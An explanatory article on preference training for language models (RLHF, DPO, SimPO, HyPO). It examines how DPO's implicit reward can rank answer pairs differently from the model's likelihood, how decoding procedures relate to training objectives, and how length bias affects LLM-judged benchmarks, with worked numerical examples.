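# Mismatch between training objectives and generation in RLHF, and whether removing it improves language models

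## What does preference training optimise, and how does a model then produce text?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers to a prompt is better. Developers apply it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to continue text, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the method emerged for problems whose goal is hard to specify. For example, most people can pick the better of two poems, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one.

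Preference training uses a formula to turn each judgement into a number that depends on the probabilities the model assigns to whole answers, then adjusts the model to improve that number. When people later use the model, a separate procedure turns its probabilities into text, which may involve randomness, search or a choice among several attempts. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have argued that training is poorly matched to this procedure, and that a closer match would give better models.

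### The probability of an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these token probabilities, each taken in the context of the tokens before it. Researchers call the model under training the *policy* and write it π. For a prompt x and an answer y with tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on:

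π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A product of hundreds of small numbers is awkward to handle, so in practice people work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum called the *summed log-likelihood* of the answer. Dividing this sum by the number of tokens in the answer gives the *average*, or *length-normalised*, log-likelihood.

Suppose a prompt is a question about the colour of a winter sky, and the answer has three tokens: "pale", "blue", and the token that ends the answer. The model gives them probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8, so the whole answer has probability 0.1. The natural logarithms of the token probabilities are −1.39, −0.69 and −0.22, so the summed log-likelihood is −2.30 and the average is −0.77.

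If every token in a six-token answer to the same prompt has probability 0.6, the log-probabilities sum to −3.06 and average −0.51. This short answer ranks above the long one by sum but below it by average. Because an extra token can never raise the sum, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, object to using it as a training reward and use the average instead. A drawback of the average is that, unlike the sum, it is not the logarithm of the probability of producing the answer.

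### From preference pairs to a reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the classical pipeline in three phases. Developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on good example answers. Next, the fine-tuned model produces two answers to each of many prompts, people mark the better one, and a second network learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the second network. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that made this recipe standard, used about 10,000 examples in the first phase, 33,000 prompts in the second and 31,000 in the third.

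To learn from pairs, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a beats b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the probability. The assumption is strong because a single score per answer cannot represent, for example, people who prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a.

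The second network, the *reward model*, is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training maximises the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded choices. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one.

The last phase looks for the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

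where the average runs over prompts from a dataset and over answers that the policy itself produces, as single draws from its own probabilities. Here π_ref is the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it. For one prompt, it is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own answers: zero if the two models agree, and larger the more the policy favours answers that the reference model finds unlikely.

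The constant β sets how strongly training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. A larger β keeps the policy closer to that point, even when moving further would earn more reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

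### DPO's implicit reward

This last phase is laborious because it uses several models and samples from the policy throughout training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) avoids both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning by using the fact that the objective above has an analytical solution.

Fix a prompt. Because the KL term is itself an average over the policy's answers, the objective is the average of r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

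log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − r(x, y) / β

Now define a new distribution by taking the reference model and boosting each answer according to its reward:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the boosted values over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this definition turns the quantity to minimise into KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). Only the first term depends on the policy. It is never negative and equals zero only when π and π_opt are the same distribution, so π_opt is the best policy.

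The next move is to read the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), since it sums over every possible string. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between scores, so it cancels. What is left, β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], is the *implicit reward*, which one can compute for any answer from two sets of token probabilities. Putting it into the reward model's loss, with the model under training in place of π_opt, gives the DPO loss for a pair:

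−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero. If training raises the probability of the earlier three-token answer from 0.05 to 0.1, its implicit reward at β = 0.1 (the paper's default) is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. An increase from 0.0005 to 0.001 would give the same reward, because the implicit reward measures change relative to the reference model. It uses summed log-likelihoods, without dividing by length.

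Each training step pushes the log-likelihood of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The push is stronger when the implicit rewards rank the rejected answer higher. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model could degenerate.

DPO was the first widely used *direct alignment algorithm*, a method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In its basic form, it uses a fixed set of pairs, and the policy generates nothing during training. DPO and RLHF share an optimum if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds and the policy can represent any distribution. Training on a finite set of pairs is not guaranteed to reach that optimum, because the loss constrains only the differences in implicit reward between paired answers in the data.

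### Turning probabilities into text

After training, the model still offers nothing but a probability for each possible next token. A *decoding procedure* has to pick.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step. It is fast and repeatable, but it can miss the most probable answer. Suppose the first token is either A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. If the most probable continuation has probability 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B, greedy decoding produces an answer with probability 0.24 and misses one with probability 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by extending each partial answer it holds with every possible token, then keeping the K most probable results. With K = 2, it finds the more probable answer in this example.

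Searching harder for the most probable output does not always give better text. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) reviews work on machine translation in which exact search often returned the empty string as the most probable translation. Dividing a translation's score by its length reduces this preference for short outputs but does not eliminate it. The paper borrows the analogy of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The single most probable result of 100 flips is 100 heads, even though that is not a typical result. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reported that beam search produced badly degenerate text even with GPT-2 Large, then a state-of-the-art model.

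The alternative is sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability. Sampling from the unmodified probabilities is equivalent to drawing a whole answer from the policy. Plain sampling sometimes picks a very unlikely token that makes the rest of the text incoherent, so two adjustments are common.

*Temperature* is a constant that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, values below 1 sharpen the distribution, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature approaches zero. *Top-p* or nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The table applies each method to a made-up vocabulary of four tokens.

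| Token | Model's probability | Temperature 0.5 | Top-p with p = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| blue | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| grey | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| white | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| seven | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |

Sampling is now more common than beam search for open-ended text, according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026). With either adjustment, users receive text from a distribution that differs somewhat from the policy in the RLHF objective.

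*Best-of-N* departs further by drawing N complete answers with any of the methods above and showing the user only the one that a reward model scores highest. The model itself does not change. If one answer in ten is good and the scorer never errs, best-of-16 delivers a good answer 81% of the time. Real scorers do err, so the benefit depends on how well they tell good answers from bad. Lambert notes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat services, which use extra computation on each query. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats any such procedure as a function that turns the policy into a new distribution over answers, and proposes training with that distribution in mind.

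### How researchers decide which model is better

Most experiments on preference training report a *win rate*, which is how often a judge prefers a model's answer to a baseline's answer to the same prompt, with a tie counting as half a win. Human judges are slow and expensive, so the judge is usually another language model. Two benchmarks of this kind appear often in the literature.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, supplies the baseline answers and acts as the judge. For each instruction, the judge outputs a probability that the new model's answer is better than the baseline, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

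However, this judge favours long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to give as much detail as possible. To correct for this, they use a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from which model is answering, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length difference to zero gives an estimate of the win rate at equal length, called the *length-controlled win rate*.

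The correction substantially reduces the bias but does not eliminate it. When the same experiment was scored with the correction, the score varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the score of Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, from 29.0% to 40.4%.

Arena-Hard is the harder test. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started from 200,000 prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models. A language model rated the prompts for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and the researchers kept 500, mostly technical problems. A judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4-0314, an earlier version of GPT-4, on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with the order swapped. The plain score has no length correction,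 and Meng and colleagues suspected that it favours longer answers.

Both benchmarks track human votes fairly well. Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena over 38 models. Over 20 leading models, Li and colleagues found 0.92 for the same benchmark and 0.93 for Arena-Hard. These figures are probably lower because the leading models are closer in quality. This matters for preference training, which often involves comparing two versions of one model that differ by a few points. A high correlation across very different models does little to show whether people would notice such a small difference.

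### Preference tuning in 2026

Preference training is less central than it was in 2022. Lambert divides post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining, into fine-tuning on example answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last scores a model's attempts at tasks whose results can be checked, such as mathematics problems with known answers. According to Lambert, preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and improves capability to a lesser extent.

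*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how the mix of training methods changed. Open recipes such as Tülu 3 in 2024 and Olmo 3 in 2025 train on example answers, then with DPO, then with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. In January 2025, DeepSeek R1 put large-scale reinforcement learning at the centre of post-training. Several leading recipes of 2026 train separate specialist models, then combine their skills by training one student model to imitate them on text that the student generates.

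*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that put post-training at 55% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computation by the end of 2026, up from 5% in early 2024. The estimates do not separate out preference tuning, whose share is likely small. Preference tuning remains the main tool for tasks with no automatic checker, and DPO-style methods remain popular because they are simple and take little computation.

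### Three separate gaps

The *ranking mismatch* occurs when implicit reward and likelihood rank two answers in opposite orders. The *decoding mismatch* occurs when training improves single samples from the policy but the deployed system uses another procedure, such as best-of-N. The *proxy gap* is the difference between what training optimises and the quality people want, and it can remain even without either mismatch.

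## How can DPO's reward and the model's likelihood rank two answers differently?

DPO's implicit reward measures how much an answer's likelihood has changed relative to the reference model. If the reference model gives one answer a much lower likelihood than another, that answer can have the higher reward and still be the less likely of the two under the trained model.

Take a prompt with one preferred and one rejected answer. The reference model gives them summed log-likelihoods of −60 and −50. After training with β = 0.1, the policy gives them −58 and −53. The implicit rewards are:

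preferred: 0.1 × (−58 + 60) = +0.2

rejected: 0.1 × (−53 + 50) = −0.3

The reward margin is +0.5, so DPO's reward ranks the two answers correctly. But the rejected answer is still e⁵, or about 150, times as likely as the preferred one. It was about 22,000 times as likely before training, so the policy has improved a great deal but still ranks the two answers in the wrong order.

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes that a positive margin means only that the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's has risen relative to the reference model. The ratio can rise a lot and still be below one, in which case the model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. The margin can also be positive when the preferred answer has become less likely. Trained values of −65 and −60 would also give +0.5, although both answers have lost probability.

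DPO's reward can also be higher for the rejected answer when the model gives the preferred one a higher likelihood. If the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −50 to the preferred answer and −60 to the rejected one, and training moves them to −53 and −58, the reward margin is −0.5 (with β = 0.1), but the preferred answer is still far more likely.

*Reward accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward, and *ranking accuracy* is the share in which it has the higher likelihood under the policy. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because people sample text from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference model.

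### How far the loss has to fall

Chen and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 gives the exact point at which a ranking becomes correct. Let c be the reference model's log-likelihood for the rejected answer minus its log-likelihood for the preferred one, so that a positive c means the reference model has the pair the wrong way round. The policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if

DPO loss on the pair ≤ −log σ(βc)

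To prove this, we define d as the policy's log-likelihood of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The DPO loss is −log σ(β(d + c)), which always falls as d grows. The policy ranks the two answers correctly once d reaches zero, so setting d = 0 in the loss gives the threshold.

In the example c = 10, so the loss must fall from its current 0.474 to −log σ(1) = 0.313. The table shows the pair from the start of training to the point where the ranking flips. The last column gives σ(−margin), the factor by which DPO scales the pair's gradient.

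| Point in training | d | Reward margin | Loss | Weight of the push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | −10 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| After training, as above | −5 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| Ranking flips | 0 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 |

Every pair starts at a loss of 0.693, however the reference model ranks its two answers. If the reference model already ranks them correctly, the loss threshold for a correct ranking is above 0.693, so the ranking stays correct as the loss falls. If it ranks them incorrectly, the threshold drops quickly with the size of the error, and at c = 50 the loss must fall to 0.0067. A falling average loss is therefore a poor guide to how many pairs the policy ranks correctly.

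Gaps much larger than 50 occur in real data. Chen and colleagues print one pair from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons between chatbot answers. A user has just said that he will check a VPN provider's reviews. The preferred answer is a long paragraph of advice about choosing a provider, and the rejected answer is "You're welcome." For the small model Pythia 2.8B, c is 457.6, and much of that gap comes from the difference in length. At β = 0.1, the loss would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ to reverse the model's ranking. Over three training runs it averaged 3.05, well above its starting value, so training made the result for this pair worse even by DPO's own measure.

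*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls the shrinking weight in the table *premature satisfaction*. Once the policy does better than the reference model on a pair, DPO gives that pair less weight, even if the policy still ranks it in the wrong order. In the paper's example, β is 1, the reference difference is −3 and the policy's is −1, which leaves a weight of 0.12. With β = 0.1, the same pair would have a weight of 0.45, close to its starting value of 0.5. So the effect is serious only when β times the reference model's error is large. For the pair with c = 50, the weight at the flipping point is 0.0067.

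*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that rank the answers better than the reference model does, but still wrongly, as trapped in an "undesirable solution space". "Trapped" is too strong, because for a single pair the gradient always points towards the correct ranking and never reaches zero. But training runs are short, so a weak enough gradient has much the same effect as none.

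Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss, has the same problem. Its target is a fixed improvement of 1/(2τ) over the reference model on each pair. Chen and colleagues show that if the reference model's error exceeds this amount, a policy with zero IPO loss ranks the pair wrongly. With τ = 0.1 the target improvement is 5, so the example pair would reach zero loss at d = −5, where the ranking is still wrong.

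### How often trained models get the order wrong

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy for four widely used models on AlpacaFarm's validation data, where several people voted on each pair, and left out ties.

| Model | Preference training | By average log-likelihood | By summed log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr 7B | DPO | 54% | 42% |
| Tülu 2 7B | DPO | 53% | 42% |
| Gemma 7B IT | reinforcement learning | 54% | 40% |
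| Llama 2 7B Chat | reinforcement learning | 53% | 40% |

Guessing would give 50%. The summed scores are probably below that because people tend to prefer the longer answer, and longer answers tend to get lower sums. The two models trained with reinforcement learning do no better than the two trained with DPO, so the low scores are not limited to direct alignment algorithms.

The small effect of preference training is more telling. On the same pairs, DPO moved Zephyr's score from 54.5% to 54.3% by average and from 41.5% to 42.1% by sum. Both of Tülu 2's scores rose by 0.2 points. However, these models may not have trained on pairs like AlpacaFarm's, so the result could reflect poor generalisation.

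A second experiment makes that explanation unlikely. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and tracked how the models ranked the pairs they were trained on. For Pythia, they followed a sample of 1,000 pairs. At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, where training would normally stop, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that were initially ranked in the wrong order. The loss had fallen throughout, mostly because margins widened on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

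Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern in the UltraFeedback dataset. Of the training pairs that a DPO model's implicit reward ranked correctly, the model's average log-likelihood ranked almost half incorrectly. That is close to what we would see if the two rankings were unrelated.

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on UltraFeedback and found a ranking accuracy of 55.9% by summed log-likelihood on held-out pairs. This is higher than the 42% Chen and colleagues found for Zephyr, but still low for a method that trains on such pairs. The two studies used different models and data, so the 14-point difference does not measure an improvement in DPO.

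Averaging log-likelihood over tokens can change the ranking in the opening example. Suppose the preferred answer has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 25. The trained averages are then −1.45 and −2.12, so the preferred answer ranks first. It also ranked first under the reference model, so by this measure training had no ranking error to correct. The example doesn't show whether either the total or the average determines what a model writes. Chen and colleagues do not offer ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and they saw win rates fall during training while ranking accuracy rose.

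### When the wrong order is the right answer to the training problem

The low accuracies look like a failure of DPO, but the same paper contains the best argument in its defence. Suppose that a share α of all raters prefers the first answer, and that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The difference between the two hidden scores is then log(α / (1 − α)). Putting this into the formula for the best policy under the RLHF objective gives Chen and colleagues' Theorem 3.1:

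π_opt(y_w | x) / π_opt(y_l | x) = [π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] × (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

DPO's exact optimum keeps the reference model's odds between the two answers and adjusts them for how strongly people prefer one over the other.

If 70% of raters prefer the first answer and β = 0.1, the optimal policy shifts the log-odds toward that answer by log(0.7/0.3) / 0.1, or about 8.5. The reference model favors the rejected answer by 10, so even a perfectly trained policy would favor it by about 1.5, making it about 4.6 times as likely as the preferred answer. The trained policy in the example favors the rejected answer by 5. Perfect training would reduce that gap by about 3.5, leaving the remaining 1.5.

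For this pair, the optimum ranks the two answers correctly only if more than 73% of raters agree. The general threshold is σ(βc), so at c = 50 more than 99.3% must agree. A smaller β lowers the threshold.

There is a good reason to want this behaviour, since the KL penalty exists to preserve what the reference model has learned, and the reference model's likelihoods reflect much besides quality. For example, "You're welcome" is a far more common string than any particular paragraph about VPN providers. A model can give good advice without making one exact wording of it more probable than a stock phrase. On this view, preference training shouldn't be expected to make the preferred answer more likely in every recorded pair, and low ranking accuracy is partly a consequence of using a reference model.

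It is unclear how much of the observed misranking the defence explains, because the two attempts to calculate it disagree. Chen and colleagues used AlpacaFarm's individual votes to compute the ranking accuracy of the exact optimum at five values of β from 0.01 to 10. When answers were ranked by summed log-likelihood, the median accuracy over those values was between 93% and 99% for the four models. On these figures, the objective accounts for only a few percentage points of the shortfall in ranking accuracy, and nearly all of the shortfall comes from training that ends far from the optimum.

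The calculation assumes generous odds of about 1,000 to 1 where all four raters agreed, which at β = 0.1 shifts the log-odds by 69. Four votes are weak evidence for such high odds, and a three-to-one split shifts the log-odds by only 11. The lowest figure for Zephyr, 90%, is also hard to believe. It must belong to β = 10, where even a unanimous vote shifts the log-odds by just 0.7. The model's figure before DPO was 41.5%, so almost half of all pairs would need a reference gap smaller than 0.7 for it to reach 90%.

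Yang and colleagues are far more pessimistic. They report that for Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1, the RLHF optimum itself ranks 45.5% of pairs in the wrong order. Here the rewards look too small rather than too large. The average adjustment to the log-odds was 0.20, while the reference model's gaps had a standard deviation of 46.7. At this β, an adjustment of 0.20 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02, which under Bradley-Terry would mean that 50.5% of people prefer the better answer. That is close to indifference, so it seems more likely that the reward scores were on some other scale. If so, the 45.5% is little more than the share of pairs that the reference model already ranked wrongly.

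The spread of the gaps still allows a rough estimate. Treating the gaps as normally distributed and keeping Yang and colleagues' other figures suggests that the exact optimum would misrank about 39% of pairs if 70% of raters preferred the better answer in every pair, and about 28% if 90% did. So the defence probably explains a substantial part of the misranking by summed log-likelihood, but not all of it.

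The defence also relies on Theorem 3.1, which assumes that the data reflect the true share of raters who prefer each answer, but most datasets record only one choice per pair. With a single label, the DPO loss keeps falling however large the margin grows, so fully minimising it would rank every training pair correctly. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF have different objectives whenever the RLHF optimum has a pair in the wrong order. That is true for one-sided labels, but if the data contained both choices in a 70:30 ratio, the DPO loss would be lowest at the same finite margin as RLHF, whichever answer was then more likely under the model. Chen and colleagues similarly point out that one rater's choice is not evidence that all raters agree. In practice, training on single labels ends when the validation loss stops improving, which may not be near the theorem's optimum.

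The other condition is that the policy can represent any distribution, which *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) calls being *tabular*. A neural network does not meet this condition, because each change to its parameters affects many answers at once. Even with ideal data and unlimited training, it may be unable to match the theorem's ratio for every pair.

### Changing DPO for the pairs that start out wrong

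Researchers were still working on the mismatch in 2026, and several of the new methods keep the reference model but limit its influence on pairs it ranks in the wrong order. Yuan and colleagues' HyPO makes a one-line change to DPO. If the reference model gives the rejected answer the higher likelihood, the loss treats the two answers as equally likely under that model. For the example pair, this raises the weight of the push from 0.38 to 0.62. With other settings equal, ranking accuracy rose from 55.9% under DPO to 60.4%, and a judge preferred the HyPO model's answers to the DPO model's 55.9% of the time. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) instead adds a penalty on the reference model's greedy answer, which applies only while the policy still gives the rejected answer the higher likelihood.

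Starting from a better reference model did not remove the problem when Yuan and colleagues tried it. Of their three models, even the best, which had already been trained with SimPO, ranked about 45% of UltraFeedback's training pairs in the wrong order. This is less surprising than it sounds, because they ranked answers by summed log-likelihood, which SimPO does not train. They also point out a risk in their own method, HyPO. Some pairs are mislabelled, and when the reference model ranks one of these correctly, HyPO pushes harder than DPO towards the wrong ranking.

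Yang and colleagues tested DPO with a deliberately bad reference model. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset, then ran preference training on the rest. DPO reached length-controlled win rates of 15% to 17% on AlpacaEval 2. Their own method, constrained preference optimisation, adds a margin that the policy must exceed, and it reached 24% to 28% starting from the same models.

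This looks like strong evidence that misranked pairs hold DPO back, but the extra margin also changes the training on pairs that the reference model ranks correctly. A further comparison using the ordinary reference model partly separates the two effects. Setting the reference model's preference to zero where it is wrong, which is essentially HyPO's rule, gave a length-controlled win rate of 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for the full method. At least in that experiment, most of the ten-point difference must come from something other than ignoring the reference model's mistakes.

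## Which likelihood, if any, decides what a model writes?

Most common decoding procedures don't rank answers by their average log likelihood, and several don't rank whole answers at all. The argument for training on likelihood depends on a different account of generation. Meng and colleagues write that the metric guiding generation is "approximately the average log likelihood" of an answer, which would mean that a reward built from that average matches how people use the model.

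### What each procedure follows

Sampling at temperature 1 returns each answer with the probability the model assigns it, so the summed log-likelihood is the logarithm of an answer's chance of appearing. Suppose a model gives a 2-token answer a probability of 0.1 and a 20-token answer a probability of 0.01. Sampling returns the short answer ten times as often, but the average log-likelihood per token ranks the long answer first, at −0.23 against −1.15. The long answer's tokens are more probable on average, but sampling must pick ten times as many of them to produce it. Length affects sampling only through the probability of the end token at each step, with no later correction.

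Greedy decoding compares only the candidates for the next token, so it can miss the more probable of two answers, as in the earlier example with first tokens A and B. If the two answers are equally long, the one it misses has both the higher total log-probability and the higher average log-probability per token.

Beam search fits the claim best. At any step, its partial answers all have the same number of tokens, so ranking them by sum or by average gives the same order. The choice matters once finished answers of different lengths compete, and the usual correction is to divide each sum by the answer's length. Zenn and Geiping (2026) note in *When are likely answers right?* that the beam search in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, includes such a correction.

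Average log-likelihood also determines the model's answer in some multiple-choice tests. One method in *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a healthcare benchmark, scores each option by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which ranks the options in the same order as average log-likelihood. Meng and colleagues cite both beam search and multiple-choice tests in support of their reward, but in a multiple-choice test of this kind the model scores the given options without writing any text.

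Their three main benchmarks used neither. For AlpacaEval 2 they sampled answers, at temperature 0.7 for the model built from Mistral's base version, 0.5 for the one built from its instruction-tuned version, and 0.9 for both Llama 3 models. They had picked 0.9 by trying five temperatures on a DPO model, which if anything favours DPO. They used greedy decoding for Arena-Hard. For MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on which a judge rates answers from 1 to 10, they followed the official settings, which vary the temperature by category. So any gains SimPO made on these benchmarks came without a decoder that ranks by the average.

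The word "approximately" allows a weaker claim, that greedy decoding and low temperatures tend to produce outputs with a higher average log-likelihood than plain samples because they favour probable tokens. But at any given length these outputs have a higher sum too, so this gives no reason to choose the average over the sum.

Chen and colleagues add that it is unclear how anyone would sample from a length-normalised likelihood, and for that reason they doubt that ranking accuracy computed with the average means much in practice. The obvious method is to draw answers in proportion to the geometric mean of their token probabilities. The weight of a 20-token answer is then its probability raised to the power 1/20, so a string of gibberish with probability 10⁻¹⁴⁰ still gets a weight of 10⁻⁷. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of that length, and almost every draw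 would be gibberish. The average can still rank a short list of sensible candidates.

### Lowering the temperature is not the same as sharpening whole answers

The *power distribution* favours the most probable whole answers by raising the probability of each complete answer to a power α above 1, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that sampling at the low temperature 1/α does not draw from this distribution, and call the belief that it does a common misconception.

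An example adapted from theirs shows the difference. The first token is A with probability 0.4 or B with probability 0.6. A has one possible continuation, and B has three equally likely ones.

| Answer | Original probability | Temperature 0.5 | Power distribution, α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, then C | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| B, then D | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| B, then E | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
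| B, then F | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

Temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities of the first tokens, which gives B a weight of 0.36 and A a weight of 0.16. The power distribution squares the probabilities of complete answers before adding them up, so B's weight is 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 and A's is still 0.16. Halving the temperature therefore makes the most probable answer rarer, because that answer starts with A. Greedy decoding picks B first, so it never produces that answer.

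In general, at temperature 1/α the probability of an answer is

π(y | x)^α / (Z₁ × Z₂ × Z₃ × …)

where Z at each position is the sum of all the vocabulary's probabilities there, each raised to the power α. Z is close to 1 where the model is confident and small where it is uncertain. Dividing by a small Z favours answers that pass through uncertain positions, such as the one after B. The two methods agree only if these constants are the same whatever the preceding tokens, as Zenn and Geiping note. Neither method divides by the number of tokens.

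### The likeliest text is often poor

Even a decoder that did maximise likelihood would be useful only if likely text were good text. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, tested this on translation, where earlier work had relied on approximate search. Their program was guaranteed to find the most probable translation. Because adding a token can only lower a translation's probability, it could safely discard any partial translation already less probable than the best complete one.

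When a model translated 2,169 English sentences into German, its most probable translation was the empty string for 51.8% of them. Exact search, which always finds the most probable output, scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation that runs from 0 to 100. Greedy decoding scored 29.3, and beam search with ten beams scored 30.3. Beam search did better than exact search because it failed to find the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences.

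They also ran exact search on the average, which comes close to a literal test of the claim about generation. On the 48% of sentences in this experiment, exact search scored 27.2 BLEU when it maximised the sum and 36.4 when it maximised the average. Ordinary beam search, which is approximate, scored 37.0 with no length correction. Dividing by length therefore closed nearly all of the gap, but exact search still did no better than beam search.

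The average log-likelihood per token has its own weakness in open-ended writing, because it can favor repetitive text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* reports that, in GPT-2, a phrase becomes more probable each time it repeats. If a 20-token passage has an average log-likelihood of −2, adding a 180-token loop in which each token has probability 0.99 barely changes the sum, from −40 to −41.8, but raises the average from −2 to −0.21. The paper also reports that human text is less probable than beam search output but more probable than plain samples, and argues that a decoder should aim for the probability level of human text, not the maximum.

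Why does beam search work at all, if its stated goal is a bad one? Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, looked for a goal that it does achieve exactly. They start from *surprisal*, the negative log-probability of a token. Greedy decoding turns out to maximise

log π(y | x) − λ × Σ (surprisal of the chosen token − lowest surprisal available at that step)²

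when λ is very large, and a similar formula over sets of answers gives beam search. The penalty discourages a very surprising token even when it would make the rest of the answer more probable. Ending a translation at once is just such a choice, because it costs one big surprise and nothing afterwards.

Meister and colleagues connect this to a hypothesis from cognitive science that people prefer sentences which spread information evenly. In their experiments, translations with more even surprisal had higher BLEU scores. This is a correlation and may not hold outside translation. They regard length normalisation as a patch, because quality still falls with wider beams even with it.

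### One meaning, many wordings

The most probable output can be bad even if the model is perfect. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and training data in which one of ten fixed bad outputs occasionally replaces a good one. A perfectly trained model divides its probability among all the good abstracts, so each gets almost none. If bad outputs make up more than 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ of the data, one of them is the most probable output, though with a share that small, sampling would practically never return it. For a short sentence with only 20 good translations, bad outputs would have to make up more than a third of the data for one of them to be the most probable.

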